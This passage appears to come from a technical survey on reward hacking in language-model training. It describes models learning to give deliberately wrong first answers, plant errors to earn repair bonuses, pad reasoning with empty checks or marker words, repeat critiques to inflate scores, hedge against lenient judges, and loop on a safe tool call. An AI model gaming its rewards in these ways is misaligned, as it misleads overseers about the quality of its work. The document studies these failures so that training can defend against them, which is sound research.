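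Jiang and colleagues explain that the model had an incentive to give arbitrary first answers, because it could then correctly judge them wrong. This route to a manufactured error is slightly different, because the mistake earns reward by being easy to judge as well as by giving the model something to repair. Under the full method, their 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 81.7% of its own solutions correctly on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, but a model that always answered wrongly and always said so would score 100% on this measure.

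This evidence, which consists of training curves and an explanation, is weaker than the chart results. Jiang and colleagues write that the share of wrong answers the model recognized fell to zero, but a model that calls every answer wrong recognizes all the wrong ones, so they probably meant the share of right answers. The verdicts alone also can't show that the first answers were bad, because the same model learned to call everything wrong in another run, where a "wrong" verdict earned credit for the revision it triggered.

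In a third variant, which rewarded only the last output, the model called every solution correct and never revised, while its first answers to the training problems kept improving. Small changes in which outputs earned reward therefore led the same system either to careless first answers or to no correction at all.

Jiang and colleagues also used a correction bonus in their main method, and it did not spoil the first answers. They tested the bonus under two ways of scaling the rewards. First-answer accuracy was 61.5% with the bonus and 62.0% without it under one, and 62.2% with it and 61.8% without it under the other. Each output was reinforced only by its own reward, so the bonus never reinforced the first answer. The results agree with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose much larger bonus also did not spoil first answers when it reinforced only the second attempt.

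Other reports from text tasks are less specific. Abbasloo and Cheng, who train models to argue against their own answers, say they have seen the exploit in their own code, but give no figures. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries over several attempts, and normally gives a correct query less reward the later it comes. In a run without this penalty for lateness, the total reward kept rising while the number of attempts first fell and then climbed back to a high level. The model relied on long series of corrections and did much worse when it had only one attempt. It may have just neglected its early attempts, since late success earned as much reward as early success, and the paper doesn't claim that the model wrote bad queries on purpose.

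Even without a bonus, a single reward for the whole output can reinforce a failed first attempt. *Learning to Correct* (2026) describes such a reward as a noisy and sometimes conflicting signal for improving that attempt, but the reward doesn't favor failing first.

Weak first answers can also have causes unrelated to the reward. In the video experiments by Lin and colleagues, first answers barely improved under ordinary training. When they stopped rewarding first answers for errors that a later revision repaired, first-answer accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Their full method raised it by 3.9 points on the Video-MME benchmark, and they attribute the rest of that gain to preventing other damage, including a gradual drift in the model's decisions during training.

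The distinction is even harder to draw for agents, which take many actions in a row. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares trained agents with the models they started from, one decision at a time. The trained agents chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a small grid game. They had little advantage early in a task and sometimes did worse than the original models, but they did better over the whole task. That advantage shrank or reversed when they were allowed few moves. An agent may look weak early on because it is gathering information, so a poor start followed by a good finish doesn't show that it spoiled its early actions.

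Outside image tasks, the direct evidence consists of one set of curves with a plausible explanation and one remark without numbers. This scarcity may reflect how researchers train text models as much as how those models behave. Several text systems credit each attempt separately, which removes the incentive to spoil the first one. Chart and box tasks also have graded scores, so a model can spoil its first answer gradually and earn more reward with each change, whereas an answer in mathematics is usually just right or wrong.

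### Seeding mistakes across a conversation

A more speculative idea, still untested, is that chat models could learn to leave easy mistakes in one reply so that they can correct them in the next. In chat training, a person or another model often judges the replies, and the model in training may have written the earlier turns of the conversation. A judge might prefer a reply that openly corrects an earlier mistake to one that continues a correct conversation, especially if the judging instructions stress honesty. Correcting mistakes would then earn extra reward.

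One objection is that usually only the last reply earns the reward, so training would teach the model to correct mistakes it finds but give no credit to the earlier reply containing the mistake.

One answer to this objection is that training may have an outer loop, in which the results of one round shape the next. Suppose a developer trained many models, discarded the worst after each round, and built the next round's conversations from the survivors' replies. Models that left themselves easy mistakes to correct in early rounds might do better in later ones. Training large language models this way would be very expensive, but a cheaper process might have a similar effect if a model wrote the conversations for its next round of training and the developer kept only replies that the judge rated well.

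Suppose the model sometimes makes small mistakes in its replies and eagerly corrects any it sees. At first, judges rate this style below plainly helpful replies but above harmful ones, so training doesn't fully remove it. The next round's conversations then contain more mistakes for the model to correct, which could raise the style's ratings. Over many rounds, it might become the model's usual way of replying.

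This argument has a gap, because any style of reply can correct a mistake once it is in the shared pool of conversations. A helpful style that also corrects mistakes would earn the same reward for corrections without losing any for making new mistakes. Seeding mistakes would spread only if the styles that did it were also unusually good at correcting mistakes, or were mostly given their own mistakes to correct.

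Training could also reward spoiled first answers more directly, without an outer loop. A developer could score a whole conversation and apply that score to every reply the model wrote in it. An early mistake would then share the reward for its later correction, as the first programs did in the chart experiments. Whether the model gained by introducing mistakes would depend on how much higher the judge scored a conversation with a corrected mistake than one that was right from the start.

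## Manufactured errors inside a single reasoning trace

In two-attempt training, a developer can look for spoiled first answers by tracking first-answer accuracy. Abbasloo and Cheng checked this for their own method and found that first-answer accuracy had not fallen in the runs that rewarded correction. A single reasoning trace has no first answer to measure, because the model commits to an answer only at the end. A model gaming the reward writes a wrong step, corrects it a few lines later and goes on to the right answer.

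If the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets the same reward as one without a mistake. The incentives change when the reward also depends on the steps. A verifier, usually a process reward model, then has to find the error, find the step that repairs it, and score the pair. Even if it finds every error and repair, the way it combines the scores can create a bad incentive.

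### One solution, with and without a detour

Suppose a charity receives 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 16 pens, sells the rest for 3 dollars each and pays 40 dollars for its stall. How much money does it have left? A correct solution takes five steps:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. 96 − 16 = 80 pens to sell.
3. 80 × 3 = 240 dollars.
4. 240 − 40 = 200 dollars.
5. The charity has 200 dollars left.

A second version of the trace adds an error and its correction after step 2. The model writes "80 × 3 = 210 dollars", then "Wait, that's wrong, because 8 × 3 is 24", and continues with step 3. This version has seven steps and reaches the same answer. In a third version, the model never notices the error, subtracts 40 from 210 and answers 170.

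Suppose the verifier gives 0.9 to each sound step, including the repair, and 0.1 to each unsound one. In the third version, the two steps that build on the error also get 0.1. "Forgiven" means the verifier deletes a repaired error and its repair before scoring. The last row adds a bonus of 0.2 for the repair.

| Rule | No error | Error repaired | Error left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
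| Average | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.053 | 0.0008 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forgiven, then averaged | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Forgiven, averaged, plus bonus | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.42 |

A model gets more reward by planting an error if the second column is higher than the first, and by repairing an honest error if the second column is higher than the third.

The sum rewards the detour because its two extra steps add 1.0 points, and a second detour would add another 1.0. If later scores also count towards earlier steps, the wrong multiplication after step 2 earns 3.7 and the right one 2.7, so training favors the error as well as its repair.

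This result depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. A detour raises the sum only if the scores of the wrong step and the repair add up to more than zero. If a sound step scores +1 and an unsound one −1, the two cancel and the detour leaves the sum unchanged.

The average and the product both penalize the detour but still give the model a reason to repair an honest error. The average is a weak deterrent in long traces, because one detour in a fifty-step solution lowers it by only about 0.015. A detour multiplies the product by 0.09 at any length. But if the verifier scores steps only 0 or 1, a single wrong step makes the product zero, and repairing the error can't raise it.

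The minimum has that problem whatever the scores are. It deters planted errors most strongly in absolute terms, but once an honest error has occurred, repairing it can't raise the score.

Forgiveness gives the clean solution and the detour the same reward, provided the verifier deletes both the error and its repair. If it deletes the error but still counts the repair, the detour's sum rises from 4.5 to 5.4. Equal rewards also don't remove detours that training has already made common, because they don't push the model back towards the clean solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same argument about wrong answers that a verifier accepts, which earn the same reward as correct ones.

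Under forgiveness, any bonus for repairs means that planting an error increases the total reward. Under the other rules, the bonus must exceed the reward lost to the detour, which is 0.11 for the average, 0.54 for the product and 0.80 for the minimum. A policy can also collect the bonus repeatedly. Under the minimum, only the first error lowers the reward, so with a bonus of 0.1 per repair, a solution with nine detours receives more reward than a clean one.

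*What Broke & Why* suggests rewarding desirable behaviors only when the final answer is correct. This stops a model from earning points for reflection when its answer is wrong, but a model that manufactures an error and then corrects it would still earn the bonus, because its final answer is right.

### Sum and minimum as training rewards

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum in training runs. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions whose steps people had marked right or wrong, and used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when the only reward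 came from an answer key.

Summing step scores failed because the policy learned to write more of the preliminary thinking steps that scored well, without ever solving the problem. These runs show that a policy will exploit a sum by adding high-scoring steps, but we can only infer that it would also add errors in order to repair them. That would require a verifier that scores repairs highly, and PRM800K has little data for training one because its annotators stopped at the first error in each solution.

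The minimum could also be exploited. When the process reward was the only reward, the model eventually began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In the run Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at training step 270. They explain that the verifier processes text from left to right, so it scores such a step without information about whether a solution follows. The minimum also makes short answers safer, since each additional step risks a lower score. Adding answer-key rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

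Under this method, every step after the worst one gets a return of zero, however good it is. The training code uses a smooth approximation, but at the published setting the wrong multiplication in the pen example would still carry 99.8% of the weight. A model trained on this reward alone would therefore learn to avoid errors but have almost no incentive to repair them. The answer-key reward restores some of that incentive, because a repair that corrects the final answer then earns credit.

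### Verifiers that credit recovery

Many process reward models treat everything after the first error as wrong, which penalizes honest recovery no matter how the step scores are combined. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and others after the model corrected its errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B accepted 79% and 27%.

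Yang and colleagues therefore added two labelling rules. "Error propagation" labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. "Error cessation" labels a step right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. They had OpenAI's o1 apply the rules, after a manual check found 96.3% of its labels acceptable, against 66.8% for GPT-4o. In the pen example, the multiplication error is still labelled wrong, but the correction and every step after it are labelled right.

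A solution's overall score is the score of its last step, so the solution with the detour and the clean one get the same score if the labels are right. When the new verifier picked the best of 64 solutions, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next best verifier. The labels after the first error account for only part of that lead. Training on the same solutions cut off at the first error gave 78.0% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the matching version trained on the full solutions.

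These tests involved choosing among outputs from a fixed model, so no policy could adapt to the verifier. If a developer used the sum of the verifier's step scores as a training reward, the incentive from the table's first row would return.

Another common way of labelling steps can miss a planted error altogether. The labeller has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and marks the step as right if any completion reaches the correct answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong step can pass this test because the model corrects it afterwards. If the wrong multiplication passed and scored 0.9, the detour's minimum score would be 0.9, the same as the clean solution's. The errors that the model repairs most easily are the most likely to pass, and they are also the easiest to plant.

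*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to repair such labels. It shows a language model the rest of the solution and asks whether any later correction addresses a flaw that began in the current step. But completion-based labels don't always produce a lenient verifier. MathShepherd, the harshest of the three models above, was trained on them.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the verifier itself. For each step $t$, it predicts the probability $\delta_t$ that the step breaks a sound line of reasoning and the probability $\rho_t$ that it repairs an unsound one. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is sound after the step is then

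$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\delta_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\rho_t$$

This is the earlier formula for final accuracy, applied to steps instead of whole answers. Suppose the verifier assigns the wrong multiplication a break probability of 0.9, assigns the correction a repair probability of 0.9, and predicts no change at the other steps. The score starts at 1, drops to 0.1 at the error, and rises to 0.91 at the correction. If repair probabilities are fixed at zero, the formula reduces to the product rule and the score stays at 0.1 after the error.

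Public data contain few labelled steps after an error, so Gan and colleagues also trained the verifier on whether each solution reached the correct answer. If the verifier rates an early step as wrong but the final answer is right, it can fit both only if it also predicts that a step in between repaired the error. A model that plants an error and then corrects it produces this same pattern.

They then used the verifier in reinforcement learning. The trained model averaged 65.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for ordinary GRPO and 63.2% for training with a verifier that could not recognize repairs. The whole lead over GRPO came from AIME, a small set of competition problems, where the trained model scored 38.9% and GRPO scored 23.3%. GRPO averaged slightly higher on the other five benchmarks.

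A model has little to gain from planting errors in this training, for two reasons. Each step receives only its own score, so the wrong step gets no share of the reward for its repair. The step scores also count only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, so a trace that repairs a planted error and reaches the right answer never receives them. The results suggest that recognizing repairs can help training under these conditions, but they don't show what a policy would do if every successful trace received credit for its repairs.

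Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, propose but have not tested a stricter form of forgiveness. Their verifier normally scores a solution by its worst step. For traces with backtracking, they would delete whatever the model has retracted and judge only what remains. They would then assess each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of an error. In the pen example, the wrong step might raise that chance by 0.8 and the repair might lower it by 0.8. The two changes would cancel out in a reward that counted both, but a reward that counted only the improvement would again be a repair bonus.

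*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) performs a similar deletion while the model is writing. When the model backtracks on a puzzle such as a Sudoku, the software replaces the failed branch with a short note about what went wrong. A verifier can still see from the note that an error occurred, so the designer has to decide whether the note should affect the score.

### Why a planted slip looks like a good recovery

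A genuine error and a manufactured one can be worded identically. If a model writes "80 × 3 = 210" and then corrects it, the trace doesn't show whether the model would have written 240 at first if corrections weren't rewarded. A verifier that reads only the trace has to look for the usual features of a good recovery, which are a clearly wrong step, a phrase that flags it, and a clean replacement.

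Researchers often build examples of a model recovering from an error. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* creates 8,416 of them by joining a wrong step, a stock phrase signalling an error and the correct step. It then searches for the same phrases to count how often trained models correct themselves. *KG-Reasoner* (2026), which answers questions by following links in a database of facts, inserts errors into correct chains of reasoning and then corrects them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) starts some training solutions with a single controlled error, such as a flipped sign or a dropped term.

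These examples train the model that writes the solutions. A verifier trained on similar examples would probably learn that a planted error followed by a neat repair is what recovery normally looks like, though none of these papers tests that.

Researchers can avoid reinforcing an error if they supply it themselves. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) gives the model a flawed beginning and trains it only on the continuation, so the model learns to correct the mistake but not to make it. Reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole trace reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

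Recoveries from honest errors are often less tidy than recoveries from planted ones. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error. In the first solution within a trace, 67.1% of the model's responses corrected the error, while 32.4% reworded the faulty logic without fixing it. In later solutions, 64.2% only reworded the faulty logic and 31.1% refused to correct it. Since planted errors are usually easier to repair, a verifier that gives higher rewards for cleaner repairs may reward planted errors more than honest ones.

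Running tests to check the repair doesn't solve this. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents and runs the software's tests before and after each attempted repair. A repair counts as effective only if it follows the agent's own diagnosis, makes failing tests pass, and a judge attributes no new failures to it. A repair that removes a bug the agent itself introduced could meet all these conditions.

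RIPPLE limits the incentive by giving no bonus for repairs. In a successful run, an effective repair receives the same credit as the rest of the run, and an ineffective one receives none. In a failed run, an effective repair is not penalized. The step that introduced the bug receives the run's ordinary credit, so training still reinforces the bug if the run succeeds.

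## Checks that test nothing, and padding with hedges

A model has to fix a manufactured error to earn reward from it. If checking itself earns reward, the model can more easily leave the answer alone and write more checks. Whether those checks have to test anything depends on how the designer measures checking. A program that counts words or tool calls can't distinguish a careful check from an empty one, and a model needs only a few tokens to sound careful.

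### Rewards for careful words

Developers have a good reason to reward signs of checking. Reasoning models often write far more than they need, but if developers reward short solutions, the models may stop checking. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) saw this in *REA-RL* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 with rewards for correct and short solutions. On GSM8K, the original model used one of the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" about once every 105 tokens. After training, it used one every 814 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%.

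Their remedy penalizes solutions in which these marker words are rare. Let $D$ be the number of marker words divided by the number of tokens, and let $D_{0.2}$ be the density that only a fifth of solutions in the training data fall below. The reward for reflection is

$$R = \min\left(0,\ \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right)$$

The threshold is one marker word per 225 tokens. A 900-token solution with four marker words gets no penalty, one with two loses 0.5, and one with none loses 1, the same amount a correct answer gets before the length reward. Marker words that cluster together count once, so "wait, wait, wait" counts the same as "wait".

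A fifth marker word would earn no extra reward, so the model has no incentive to fill its solution with marker words. Deng and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold of one marker word per 157 tokens, which two-fifths of the solutions in the training data did not meet. Solutions were longer under this threshold, at 97% of their original length compared with 84% under the normal one, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was slightly lower, at 81.0% compared with 81.6%.

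Below the threshold, though, the model earns reward for the words regardless of what follows them. It can write "let me check" four times in 900 tokens and check nothing. Four real checks would lengthen the solution and reduce the length reward. The program also counts "but" in sentences that have nothing to do with checking.

The results don't settle whether the model did this. With the refined length reward, adding the reflection penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.1% to 92.7%, and average accuracy from 77.4% to 82.1%. Empty reflection phrases alone are unlikely to have caused those gains. But the solutions also grew from 51% to 72% of their original length, so the gains may have come from more reasoning in general rather than from reflection. When the researchers cut the trained model's reasoning at the point where it seemed to have reached its answer, they removed 19% of the tokens,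 and average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. They take the extra text as a sign that the model still reflects, but it could also be mostly checks that do little.

### Policies that learned to repeat a check

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) describe an agent that ended up doing nothing but checking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations with fourteen tools, one of which reviewed the slides made so far. After each action, the agent's reward was the change in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. The review tool always reported success, even when there were no slides to review. After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of its test presentations. After 1,000 steps, it called the review tool on all 35 of its turns and made no slides, for a total reward of 0.35.

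By the same accounting, a typical presentation from the agent at step 200 would have earned more than the loop, about 1.0, mostly for quality. The review tool was attractive because it was safe. During training, the penalty was 1 point for a failed tool call and 2 for output that the software couldn't read. Average reward rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1, and the best rewards reached only zero, so the agent seems to have gained mainly by avoiding penalties.

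Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the 0.01 bonus, the lack of a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the sampling of only two attempts at a time. With two attempts, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 however small the gap, so a difference of 0.01 points can count as much as a whole presentation. The part of the reward based on changes in quality had no such loophole, because a review that changes nothing earns nothing from it.

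Repetition also raised reward in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to compare two responses, criticize them and decide which was better. The models earned reward for the right verdict, plus a process reward for critiques that resembled one written by a person. The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. Adding criticisms never lowers recall, and the model learned to produce far too many. Its training reward went up while its benchmark results got worse.

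The researchers then switched to a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's. Random extra points lowered this score. But late in long training runs, the model began to repeat the same criticisms. Its responses became very long and its process reward rose, while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

Repeating a point can inflate F1 if the scorer counts every copy as a match. Suppose the person made one point and the model made four, one of which matches. Recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4, below the 0.5 that Wang and colleagues required. If the model makes the matching point three times, three of its six points match and F1 rises to 0.67. The researchers responded by instructing the model that compared the critiques to look for repeated arguments first. The runs also used a learned scorer, which may have had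 other weaknesses.

The best figures on how far reward and accuracy can separate come from a search agent that earned extra points for good research habits instead of reflection. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the run, in which reward was still rising at step 1,302. The agent earned points for correct answers and for answers supported by the text it had found, and lost points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. The share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, although by then its training score had reached about 0.50 and its score for supported answers was about 88%.

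Verma first suspected that the agent was running out of space and doubled the length limit, but the collapse came back at step 1,416. The agent could earn points for looking well sourced and economical even when its answer was wrong, and those points were easier to earn than points for correctness.

### How often ordinary checks change anything

A large number of useless checks in a model's reasoning doesn't show that it has gamed a reward, because reasoning models write plenty of them without any known reward for checking. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split solutions by four models into steps and had GPT-5 label them. Often about a third or more of the steps were reflective, meaning the model monitored, questioned or revised its own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, roughly 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others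 reconsidered the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model already had.

A check that confirms a result may still have tested it. If 95% of a model's intermediate results are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. The labels show how seldom a recheck changed anything, but not how many errors the rechecks would have caught if the models had made more. A better sign of waste is that all four models reflected most often on MATH problems, which are easier than the AIME competition problems in the same study. If models checked where they were likely to be wrong, they should have reflected more often on the AIME problems.

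In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens when a model checks a wrong first answer. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often go over an answer again after reaching it. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Both models mostly repeated their earlier reasoning and seldom looked for the cause of an error.

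More thorough reflection can work better. The researchers took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct itself, cut off the reasoning after the wrong answer, and prompted the model to look for causes, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model then corrected 43. The experiment covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would turn wrong, and the model might have corrected some of the 43 on any second try. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored its own work more effectively without this help, so no single rate of useless checks applies to every model.

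Models can also write a reasonable critique and then fail to act on it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to invent trick questions like those psychologists use, with an obvious wrong answer and a less obvious right one. Each model then explained why its rejected questions had failed and tried again. The same kind of failure recurred in 97 of 120 cases. This doesn't prove that the critiques had no effect, because a common fault will often recur by chance. The average share of valid questions also rose from 23% to 44%.

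Words that usually accompany a check are a poor guide to whether one takes place. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing "wait", "check", "maybe", "alternatively" and a dozen or so similar words. QwQ's solutions to three sets of competition problems became 16% to 31% shorter, while its accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.3 points on two sets and fell by 2.0 on the third. In one example, Qwen3-32B still noticed and rejected a false root of an equation. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks, including one benchmark where Kimi-VL's dropped from 34.8% to 27.5% when its reasoning became 60% shorter.

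A reward that counts the words models usually use when checking their work may miss a model that checks without them and reinforce one that uses them without checking. Evidence of gaming would have to come from a change during training, such as a model that makes more checks than it did before the reward but catches no more errors.

### Hedging as protection from a judge

Unlike an empty check, which only appears to test a claim, a hedge weakens it. Many hedges are honest, since a model that is unsure of a step should indicate its doubt. Hedging becomes padding when the model does it because the scorer treats hedged claims leniently. None of the training runs above measured hedges separately from other text, so the argument that rewards encourage hedging depends mainly on how the scoring works.

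In the pen problem, a right step gets 0.9 and a wrong one, such as "80 × 3 = 210", gets 0.1. A lenient judge might give 0.6 to "this may come to 210, though I should double-check", because it doesn't assert anything false. A model would then score higher on average by committing to a step only when it is more than 62.5% sure of it. If the judge gave hedged steps 0.85, the model would have to be about 94% sure.

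The minimum rule, which scores a solution by its worst step, strongly deters planted errors but makes hedging even more attractive. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. If it commits itself at every step, it has about a 35% chance of getting them all right, and its lowest score averages 0.38. If it hedges every step, it gets 0.6 for certain. Hedging would still score higher on average if the judge gave hedged steps only 0.4.

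A judge could remove the advantage of hedging by scoring the claim without its hedge, so that "this may come to 210" counts as "this is 210". The model would then gain nothing by adding disclaimers or by expressing honest doubt, though a person reading the solution might find the honest doubt useful.

A second kind of hedge is to offer several answers at once. This works against any scorer that rewards the right answer without penalizing the accompanying wrong ones enough. The closest observed case is the critique models trained with recall, which wrote far too many criticisms and were rewarded if the right ones were among them.

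A milder version of the problem affects F1. Verma's search agent was scored for correctness with F1, which here measures the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer. If the agent assigns Paris and Lyon a 50% probability each, guessing either one earns 0.5 on average. Answering "Paris, Lyon" earns 0.67 every time, because it contains the right word and one wrong one. Verma doesn't report answers of this kind. An answer key that accepts only one final answer prevents them, although the reasoning before it can still mention any number of candidates without penalty.

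When a reward counts reflection words, a model can raise its score by repeating doubts. "But I may be wrong" contains one of the marker words in *REA-RL*, so it counts as much as the start of a real check. The experiment that banned reflection words is weak evidence that much of this doubt does little for accuracy, since the banned list included "maybe" and "hmm". But the list also included words for checking, so we can't tell from this experiment what effect either group had alone.

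Models also hedge more when they are struggling. In the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that Chen and colleagues labelled, tentative guesses made up a larger share of the steps in wrong solutions than in right ones. They also came later in wrong solutions, on average 47% of the way through, compared with 35% in right ones. If hedging increases during training, the developer would need to rule out harder questions as the cause before blaming the reward.

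### Paying for good behavior only when the answer is right

After the search agent collapsed, Verma made its points for good habits depend on correctness. Let $f$ be the score for correctness, from 0 to 1, and let $B$ be the total of the other points and penalties. The new reward was

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,B, \qquad \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

The multiplier in front of $B$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct answer. A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for looking well sourced.

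Verma writes that this stopped the reward hacking. Elsewhere in the book, a version without the gate kept training but performed worse, which supports a weaker claim. Verma also argues that the gate has to open smoothly so that the reward stays differentiable. But this kind of training never differentiates the reward, as Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam explain. The smooth gate does let the agent earn some reward for good habits when its answer is only partly right.

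The gate works only if the model gets some answers right. On tasks so hard that almost every attempt fails, the gate cancels nearly all the extra points, so the model learns nothing about good habits either. Verma suggests training on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

Padding still increases a model's reward when the bonus for checks is limited to right answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, earns 1 for each right answer, and can earn an extra 0.2 by padding its solutions with checks. If every answer can earn the bonus, padding increases the model's average reward as long as its accuracy stays above 40%. If only right answers can earn it, accuracy has to stay above 50%. The limit reduces the accuracy the model can lose and still come out ahead from 20 percentage points to 10, which is still a large loss.

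GRPO makes the problem worse on easy questions. Suppose all four attempts at a question are right, and one of them gets a small bonus for an empty check. Because GRPO scales rewards by their spread, even a tiny bonus then has as much effect as a large one, just as with a correction bonus. When all four attempts are wrong, the gate keeps padding from being the only difference between their rewards. *REA-RL* has no gate on its reflection reward but gets some of the same protection by skipping questions that every attempt gets wrong.

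A gated bonus can therefore teach a model to pad its solutions to the questions it finds easiest, where checks are least useful. Models already recheck more on easier problems, so this padding would be hard to distinguish from their usual rechecking.

The gate is also weaker when a model can guess the answer. A model choosing between two responses is right half the time by chance. Wang and colleagues, who trained the models that write critiques, found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. On mathematics problems, right answers rarely came with bad reasoning. Their published reward counts the quality of the critique only when the verdict is right, but they don't say whether they were using this rule when their model began repeating itself.

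### Paying only for reflection that helps

A stricter approach is to reward a reflection only if it brings the model closer to a good answer. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for creative writing, which has no answer key. It takes a reference response to each prompt and, after each step of the policy's reasoning, measures how likely that response is given the prompt and the reasoning so far. A step counts as productive if it contains a marker such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and makes the reference response more likely.

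If $k$ steps count as productive reflections, the reflection reward is $\tanh(k/2)$, which rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. This reward makes up 70% of the total. The other 30% depends on how the finished output compares with 15 others for the same prompt, again judged by how likely it makes the reference response. The table shows how much each productive reflection adds to the total.

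| Productive reflections | Reward for reflection | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The cap makes an endless loop of checks pointless, because those after the fourth or fifth add almost nothing to the reward. GRPO is also unlikely to magnify these tiny additions, since the comparison between outputs normally keeps their rewards well spread. But the first few reflections add a lot. A single productive reflection adds slightly more than the 0.30 an output gains by moving from last to first among the 16.

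The likelihood test makes those first few harder to fake than a word count would, because an empty "wait" that makes the reference response less likely earns nothing. But any increase in likelihood earns the same reward, however small. Jiang and colleagues chose this rule to keep random fluctuations in likelihood from being exploited. It prevents a large fluctuation from earning a larger reward, but a small one still earns the full reward.

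If an empty reflection is equally likely to raise or lower the likelihood, a policy that writes eight of them will earn an average of 0.64 out of a possible 0.70. The policy doesn't have to predict which ones will count, because the reflection reward doesn't penalize the rest.

The policy can also attach a marker to work it would have done anyway. If a step develops the plot of a story and makes the reference response more likely, adding "wait" at the start makes it count as a productive reflection. Splitting one useful step into three, each with its own marker, could raise the reward from 0.32 to 0.63 without any additional thought. The test measures whether the whole step helped, so it can't show that the reflection was what helped.

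The experiments give some reason to worry about relying on this reward alone. When Jiang and colleagues removed the comparison between finished outputs, the score on one creative-writing benchmark fell from 72.9 to 68.6, below the 71.9 the model scored before reinforcement learning. They suggest that the model may have learned to look thoughtful without writing better. But it still scored higher than before reinforcement learning on two of the four writing benchmarks, and the scores vary enough that the losses are only suggestive. Removing the reflection reward instead lowered one benchmark score from 49.8 to 41.6, so that reward may help when combined with the comparison. The main training run lasted only 26 steps, which left little time for the model to learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

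The rule also allows manufactured errors, because it rewards every rise in likelihood but doesn't penalize falls. Suppose a bad step lowers the reference response's log-likelihood from −200 to −220, and a step beginning with "wait" raises it to −210. The second step counts as productive, although the reasoning is still worse than before the bad step. The comparison between finished outputs may offset some of the reward by deducting 0.02 for each place lost. If the policy undoes the damage completely, it loses no places and keeps the reward for the repair.

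## Crediting only net improvement

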